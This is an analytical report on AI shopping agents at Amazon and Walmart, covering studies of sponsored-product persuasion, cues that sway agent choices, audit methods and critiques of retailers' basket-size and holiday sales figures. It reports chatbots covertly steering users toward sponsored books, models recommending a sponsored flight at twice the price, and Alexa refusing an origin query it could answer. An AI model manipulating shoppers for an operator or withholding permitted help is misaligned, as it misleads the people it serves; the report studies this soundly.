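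The agents' own explanations of company decisions are the most quoted evidence and also the weakest. Alexa told the researchers that 40 to 50% of Amazon's active sellers are based in China and that a filter for American goods would direct shoppers away from many of them. Sparky described the failure to flag false labels as "a business calculation, not a legal justification". A language model can produce a plausible reason for a company's decision without any record of how the company made it, so neither answer shows what managers at Amazon or Walmart decided.

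The change of wording is better evidence. Alexa could find American reels, so a lack of data doesn't explain its first refusal. Amazon called the suggestion that it intentionally withholds such information "fundamentally wrong". It said Alexa currently sends customers who ask about a product's origin to the product page, to keep its answers accurate. That could explain why Alexa refused the first question, but not why it answered the one about China.

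Legal caution could explain the difference. The FTC can seek civil penalties for false "Made in USA" labels, and its rule on them doesn't cover "Made in China". A company might therefore stop its assistant from repeating "Made in USA" claims without meaning to protect Chinese sellers. Whatever the motive, American manufacturers could lose sales, and a shopper who accepts the first refusal wouldn't know that the store stocks what she wants.

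Walmart declined to comment, according to TechSpot's *Senators urge FTC to investigate whether Amazon and Walmart chatbots obscure* (2026).

An industry group had asked for an investigation before the senators did. The Alliance for American Manufacturing's *Request for Investigation of Online Marketplace AI Shopping Tools* (2026) lists seven questions for the FTC, including whether the assistants are more likely to recommend foreign products than comparable American ones. The July report doesn't settle this, because refusing to answer a question about origin is different from ranking American products lower when a shopper asks for a reel without mentioning origin. The question is a good one, though the alliance has an interest in the answer because it represents manufacturers and the steelworkers' union.

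### When the operator tells the agent what to sell

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what happens when a store instructs its chatbot to promote certain products. The researchers asked 2,012 people who often read e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue. They had secretly picked a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would take a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

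Participants either used an ordinary search page or talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Those who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| How the store promoted the books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
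|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without revealing it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first made little difference, but persuasion nearly tripled the rate on the search page. The labels did not significantly reduce the effect of persuasion. So the risk from an ad in Sparky or Alexa depends heavily on whether the assistant only displays the product or also argues for it.

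The participants did not seem to regret their choices much. When the researchers offered them $1 instead of the book, those the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as the others. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points. But an e-book is cheap and the same reader can enjoy many different books, so a shopper might feel differently about a $300 vacuum cleaner.

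The researchers wrote the instructions to persuade, so the experiment shows what a store could do but isn't evidence that Amazon or Walmart does it. A store whose agent fills the cart might not need to persuade customers, since the agent could add the sponsored product and customers might not replace it.

A higher price doesn't reliably stop a model from following such instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models, with mild encouragement from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative.

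The follow-up tested four short requests that users could add to protect themselves. The best one cut sponsored recommendations to zero on two OpenAI models and by a factor of 47 on ten open-source models. Its title suggests asking for a table, which makes it harder to leave out a cheaper flight. This only helps if the shopper reads the answer before the agent buys anything.

### What sways an agent without instructions

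An agent with no sponsor still has to choose between similar products. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store to find out what influences that choice. Each page showed eight real Amazon products, such as staplers or toothpastes, in two rows of four. The researchers shuffled the positions, changed prices, ratings and review counts slightly, and added tags at random. They told three AI models to pick a good product for a typical person.

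Because the changes were random, the researchers could separate a tag's effect from the product's quality. Their statistical model gives each product a score *U*, and the chance that the agent picks product *j* is *e*^*U*ⱼ divided by the sum of *e*^*U* over all eight products. With Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" tag, which imitates a store's endorsement, adds 1.06 to a product's score. This multiplies the product's odds by *e*^1.06, or about 2.9, which would raise a 10% chance of being picked to about 24%.

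The table shows this for a product that each model would otherwise pick 10% of the time. The last two rows are calculated from the published coefficients, assuming the other seven products stay the same.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
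| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

A seller would gain far more from the store's endorsement than from a 10% price cut. The "Sponsored" tag makes the models slightly less likely to pick a product, but an advertiser also buys a better position, which can easily outweigh the tag's effect. The store controls both endorsements and positions, so it can influence what an agent picks even if the agent isn't designed to favor the store.

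Sellers can influence agents through product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. This made no significant difference in three-quarters of the tests, but in the rest it often helped a great deal. One phone case gained 23.6 percentage points with Gemini.

Shoppers can reduce some of these effects by being specific. The three models almost never failed when the researchers named a budget, colour or brand. Telling the models to favour low prices also weakened the effect of the "Overall Pick" tag, but telling them to ignore a product's position barely helped.

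Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the monetary value of sales text. They showed a model two matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase shows how much the sentence is worth to a seller.

With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" offset a price increase of 12.9%, or about $17 on $130 headphones. "Recommended by audio experts" offset 19.8%, but "Only a few left in stock" offset only 1.6%. The audio experts' recommendation did almost nothing for a coffee machine, so relevance affected the model's choices somewhat. The first two claims had much less effect on the Claude Sonnet model tested, offsetting less than 2% each.

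Praise in a product's description can still sway newer models. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how models choose software tools, a task close to what companies' agents do on AWS Marketplace. GPT-5.4 mini chose a tool 43 percentage points more often when its description was loaded with praise. Checkable claims had no extra effect in these tests, so a seller with real evidence may gain little over one who only boasts.

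Outside agents that deal with many shops may also favour whichever shop replies first. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated a market in which customers' agents negotiated with agents for businesses such as restaurants. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as better quality. An agent that asks five shops for a drawing tablet might therefore buy from the one with the fastest software. The agent's maker could reduce this bias by withholding the replies from the model until all five have arrived.

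### What an audit would need

These percentages don't transfer to Sparky or Alexa for Shopping. The experiments used general models with short instructions, whereas the retailers' assistants also use purchase history, stock data and ranking systems that outsiders can't inspect. Results varied widely even among the models tested.

The effect of position is more likely to carry over, at least for outside agents, because Allouah and colleagues also found it when they gave the models a plain data list instead of a web page. The order in which Walmart's Gateway sends products to an agent could therefore affect what the agent buys.

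Outsiders can test the retailers' assistants only by asking questions and recording the answers. For *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), researchers typed questions to Rufus by hand in Amazon's app. An auditor could expand the made-in-USA test by the same method, asking about 200 kinds of product with both the American and the Chinese wording and repeating each question five times from new accounts. At a minute per question, the 2,000 questions would take about 33 hours.

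Repeating a request matters because a single surprising answer could be chance. Rufus gave consistent replies in the 2025 audit, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that chatbots often recommend different products when someone asks again.

Even with thousands of an assistant's answers, an outsider may not be able to tell why it prefers a product. When Rule of Thumb repeated The Markup's analysis, several models predicted Amazon's rankings about equally well. Amazon's ownership of the brand was the most important factor in each model, but the factors after it differed. An outsider studying a shopping assistant would have the same trouble separating the effect of an advertising payment from that of a good rating or fast delivery.

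An auditor with access to the retailer's systems could test this directly by giving Sparky the same photographed list 1,000 times with advertising switched on and 1,000 times with it switched off. If the $16.99 plates appeared in 60% of the carts with advertising on and 35% of those with it off (invented figures), advertising would be affecting the choice. The auditor would also need the instructions given to the model, the products it considered and a record of which sellers had paid.

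The questions an assistant asks should be checked too. If it asks the aunt which brand she likes but never asks about her budget, it can steer her towards more expensive markers before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this issue using simulated shoppers.

Any result could also go out of date quickly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row of the page to the top. An auditor would have to repeat the test whenever the retailer changed its model.

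## Do shoppers buy more when an agent helps?

Walmart and Amazon both report that customers who use their assistants place orders about 40% larger. That doesn't show that the assistants make people buy more, because customers may use an assistant when they already have a lot to buy. Agents shopping on their own still placed well under 1% of online orders around Thanksgiving 2026.

### What Walmart reported

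Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, gave the company's latest figures to analysts on 19 November. Gelonghui reports that US use of Sparky more than doubled in a year and that customers who use it have 40% larger baskets. Furner said these customers find more of the products they want.

Both numbers are vague. "Use" could mean people or conversations. Sparky only launched in June 2025, so Walmart was comparing the latest quarter with one in which many customers had probably never heard of it. "Basket size" could mean money or items, and 格隆汇 doesn't specify which, or identify the customers Walmart compared with Sparky's users.

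Walmart had previously published a clearer figure, that Sparky users spent 35% more per order than the average customer (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). That average includes Sparky users, which makes the gap look smaller than it would in a comparison with everyone else. If Sparky users placed 10% of all orders, spending 35% more than the average would be the same as spending 40% more than everyone else. A change in the comparison group could therefore explain the whole increase between the two announcements, and Sparky's influence may not have grown.

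Best writes that using Sparky "has led to" the 40% increase. That goes further than the figure allows.

### A 40% gap with no effect

Suppose customers do two kinds of shopping. A large shop costs $100 and a small one costs $40, whether or not the customer uses Sparky. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Sparky users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a large shop | $100 | $100 |
| Cost of a small shop | $40 | $40 |
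| Share doing a large shop | 55% | 20% |
| Average order | $73 | $52 |

Sparky users spend an average of $73 per order (55% of $100 plus 45% of $40), and non-users spend $52 (20% of $100 plus 80% of $40). Users spend 40% more per order even though Sparky hasn't changed what anyone spends.

Something like this probably happens at Walmart, though nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gap it explains. People are probably more likely to photograph a nine-line Christmas list than a list that just reads "milk". Sparky's party planning and recipes also attract people who need several things at once.

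The gap could exist even if Sparky reduced spending. If it helped each user doing a large shop to save $5, the users' average would drop to $70.25, which is still 35% more than the non-users' $52. The two averages alone aren't enough to tell whether Sparky raised or lowered spending.

Walmart could compare each customer's orders before and after she started using Sparky. This would account for the possibility that Sparky's users are richer or have larger families. But if a customer first tried Sparky in the week she was hosting Christmas dinner, her order would have grown anyway.

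Baskets can also grow without customers spending more over a month. A customer who places one $100 order instead of two $50 orders doubles her basket size but spends the same amount.

### Amazon's figures

Amazon's comparison has the same weakness. Jassy said in July that the assistant's US users spend over 40% more per order than other customers, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Puts AI Agents to Work as Sales Top $200 Billion* (2026). Jassy at least specified the comparison group and the unit. But someone choosing a $300 vacuum cleaner has more reason to ask for advice than someone reordering $12 batteries, so the assistant's users would probably have larger orders even if its advice had no effect.

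If Amazon also counts people who only saw the assistant's answer to an ordinary search as users, the assistant's users may resemble Amazon's other customers more than Sparky's users resemble Walmart's other customers.

Wahba cites an estimate by the consulting firm Kearney that Amazon's assistant supported $12 billion of "incremental" sales in 2025, about 2% of the company's business. These are sales that Amazon wouldn't have made without the assistant. To calculate them, Kearney would need to know what the same customers would have bought on their own.

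A careless calculation could produce a similar number even if nobody bought anything extra, as in the invented example. Sparky users in that example spend $21 more per order than non-users, and counting that gap as incremental across 570 million orders gives about $12 billion. Kearney may have used a better method, but its estimate is only as reliable as its assumption about what customers would otherwise have done.

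### More items or more money?

Researchers found a similar gap with a much simpler tool, a screen on a supermarket trolley. *Shoppers who used smart trolley screens spent 32% more, study finds* (Salvador, 2026) describes an analysis of 12,418 shopping sessions at a German supermarket. When customers used the screen, their baskets were worth 32% more and contained 25% more items, and their visits lasted 23% longer. The researchers hadn't randomly assigned customers to use the screens, so the results don't show that the screens caused the difference. People doing a big weekly shop spend longer in the store and have more reason to look at a screen.

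A retailer can truthfully advertise an increase in basket size measured in either items or spending, and the two can differ greatly. Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, reports that shoppers who order through a brand's own shopping agent buy 23% more items but spend only 8% more per order, according to 钛媒体's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元，AI及智能体将影响758亿美元销售* (2026). Their average item therefore costs about 12% less.

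A basket can also be worth more without containing more items, for example if Sparky picks the $16.99 Christmas plates instead of a plain pack. Walmart would earn more from that order, but the customer might not be better off.

Salesforce also compares retailers with each other, but its figures vary widely. Before Thanksgiving, it said that sales at brands with shopping agents were growing seven times as fast as sales at brands without them. After the holiday weekend, they were growing 69% faster, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026). If sales at brands without agents had grown by 6%, the first figure would imply growth of 42% at brands with them, and the second about 10%. A company that can afford to build a shopping agent early may also have a better website and a larger advertising budget, which could explain its faster growth.

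### Visits from chatbots

When a shopper asks ChatGPT about headphones and clicks a link to a store, the store can record that the visit came from ChatGPT. The software company Adobe uses such records to compare visits from AI tools with visits from other sources, such as email and paid search. Its main measure is the conversion rate, the share of visits that end in a purchase.

On Cyber Monday, 30 November, visits from AI tools were 72% more likely to end in a purchase than other visits, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). A year earlier the advantage was 17%. *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (Sugue, 2026) reports a larger advantage of 90% for September 2026.

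Adobe also publishes revenue per visit, which equals the conversion rate multiplied by the average order value. The last column of the table is revenue per visit divided by the conversion rate, which shows roughly how large these shoppers' orders were.

| Visits from AI tools, compared with other visits | Conversion rate | Revenue per visit | Implied order value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Monday 2025 | 17% higher | 35% higher | 15% higher |
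| September 2026 | 90% higher | 83% higher | 4% lower |
| Cyber Monday 2026 | 72% higher | 103% higher | 18% higher |

In September, people who came from AI tools bought more often than other shoppers, but their orders were slightly smaller. On Cyber Monday their orders were larger than other shoppers', though by much less than 40%. Order size seems to depend partly on what people are shopping for, since many wait until Cyber Monday to buy expensive electronics.

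A higher conversion rate doesn't necessarily mean extra sales either. Suppose ten people are thinking about buying headphones and five of them will. If they research headphones on the store's website, each might visit three times, which gives five purchases from 30 visits, or a conversion rate of 17%. If they research them in a chatbot and each click through to the store once, the store still sells five pairs, but from ten visits, so its conversion rate triples to 50%.

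This probably isn't the whole explanation. On Cyber Monday, visitors from AI tools spent 94% more time on the stores' sites than other visitors and viewed 47% more pages per visit. Many of them were therefore still choosing when they arrived. They may simply have been more serious about buying than people who tapped an advert on social media.

Conversion rates for in-house assistants and for purchases inside a chat would be hard to compare with Adobe's. Sparky's users are already in Walmart's app, but someone who asks ChatGPT about tents may only want to know how to waterproof one. If OpenAI counted every conversation about tents, ChatGPT's conversion rate would be very low even if most people who wanted a tent bought one.

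Walmart's experience with ChatGPT is hard to interpret for another reason. In March 2026, Walmart moved checkout from the chat to its own site, which could mean that sales were disappointing or that it wanted to keep customers and their data on its site.

### The 2026 holiday figures

Americans spent $48.6 billion online from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday, 9.9% more than in 2025, according to Adobe. Cyber Monday brought in a record $15.6 billion. Estimates of AI's share of such sales range from a fifth to almost nothing, mainly because they count different things.

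The broadest measure is sales that AI "influenced". 钛媒体 reports that Salesforce expected AI and agents to influence $75.8 billion of purchases worldwide between 24 and 30 November, or 21% of online sales. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) explains that such figures count purchases in which AI played any part. They might therefore include a purchase by someone who asked a chatbot for gift ideas and ignored the answer.

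Clicks from AI tools, a narrower measure, rose 91% on Cyber Monday from a year earlier, but from a low level. Wahba cites an analysis by the consulting firm Bain that put AI assistants at less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. Even at 1% of traffic, and with the doubled revenue per visit that Adobe found, these visits would bring in only about 2% of online revenue.

The narrowest measure is orders that an agent placed. Forter, which sells fraud-prevention software, counted 197 times as many of these across its merchants in the five days to Cyber Monday as in the 2025 peak season. The multiple is so large mostly because agents placed very few orders in 2025.

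Much of the recent growth came from Muse. In the week of 21 September, when Forter first detected Muse, agents' orders were 229% higher than a month earlier. By the last week of November, Muse was placing 53% of agents' orders, ahead of xAI's Grok at 19% and ChatGPT at 18%. Muse also changed how agents buy. Forter classes it among the agents that use a store's ordinary web pages. Agents placed 15% of their orders through those pages in early September and 80% in late November. The rest went through interfaces made for software.

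Agents' share of all orders is less certain. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts it at about one order in 6,150, or 0.016%, although more than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose. *美国黑五消费* (虎嗅网, 2026) puts it at 0.4% of transactions, about 25 times as high.

虎嗅网 also reports that agents accounted for 0.2% of spending, which would make their average order half the size of everyone else's if both of its percentages covered the same orders. The same article cites Forter's finding that agents' orders are more than twice as large as others, so the percentages probably come from a different set of purchases than Forter's. Agents' share of orders is below half a percent in both estimates.

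In Forter's data, agents' orders averaged $218 this season, compared with $98 for orders people placed directly. The selection effect in the earlier example could explain this gap too. Over 90 days, agents' travel bookings averaged $509 and their food deliveries $119, so an agent used mainly for flights will have a high average even if it doesn't lead anyone to spend more. A few expensive purchases also raise the average considerably, since 72% of agents' orders cost less than $200.

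### Would people let an agent pay?

Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. *Consumers warm up to agentic AI purchases* (Walk-Morris, 2026) covers a survey that found growing trust in AI to buy things, although shoppers still preferred a human step in the process. They would presumably rather approve each order than give an agent a spending limit.

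Surveys about trust in AI often cover advice instead of payment, and people who trust a chatbot's suggestions may still want to place the order themselves. In a Salesforce survey of 501 Australians, 78% trusted the recommendations they got from AI and 37% had tried a personal AI agent, according to Dynamic Business' *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week*. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

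Only 23% say they trust AI with transactions, but that is still far higher than agents' share of orders. Some of them may not have an agent that works at their usual store, a problem that Amazon's block on Muse has probably made worse. Others may see no reason to use one. 虎嗅网 argues that online stores have already made payment easy, so an agent saves little time on a packet of tissues but could save hours of research on a $2,000 computer. That would also help explain why agents' orders are expensive.

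Some evidence supports the shoppers who hesitate. In autumn 2026, Visa told 22 agents to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Each agent made 15 attempts, and Wahba reports that only 57% of all the attempts led to a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or didn't ask useful questions, such as whether the television had to work well for games. If people had bought the unsuitable products, many would have returned them, and a retailer that only counted orders would have recorded the mistakes as sales.

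### How to measure the effect

A randomised trial that measured spending could show whether an assistant makes people buy more. Some experiments have already randomly assigned people to AI shopping assistants, including the one in which chatbots promoted sponsored e-books, but that experiment measured which book people chose rather than how much they spent.

Walmart could test whether Sparky increases spending by hiding it from a random half of two million customers. With groups that large, both halves would contain almost the same proportion of big families, people hosting Christmas and people who need only a few items. Any clear difference in their later spending would be due to Sparky.

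Walmart would have to compare everyone in the two groups, including customers who could see Sparky but never opened it. Comparing only Sparky's users with the other group would again mean comparing large shopping trips with small ones.

Suppose that after three months, customers with Sparky have spent an average of $610 and those without it $600. Customers with Sparky have also returned $4 more of what they bought, so the real difference is $6. If a fifth of them used the assistant, and seeing it made no difference to the rest, the effect was $30 per user. (These figures are invented too.)

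The trial has to be large because customers' spending varies a lot. If spending typically differed from the average by about $800 (the standard deviation), a trial with a million customers in each group would measure the $6 difference to within about $2. With 10,000 in each group, the margin of error would be about $22, too wide for Walmart to tell whether Sparky had any effect. Small studies by outsiders would be unlikely to detect an effect of this size.

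Three months of purchases are also a better measure than a single order because some customers may only be buying earlier than they otherwise would. A customer who lets Sparky add a large box of detergent in November may buy none in January. Others may spend more at Walmart but less at Target, which benefits Walmart but doesn't mean they buy more overall. To detect shifts between stores, researchers would need card records or receipts from other stores for a sample of customers in each group.

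If a husband can use Sparky and his wife can't, he may add her shopping to his order, so Walmart should assign all members of a household to the same group in the trial.

A retailer that doesn't want to take an assistant away from anyone could randomise who gets a new feature first. Amazon had an opportunity to do this in November, when it invited a small group of customers to order by text message. If it chose them at random, it could compare their spending with that of customers it hadn't yet invited.
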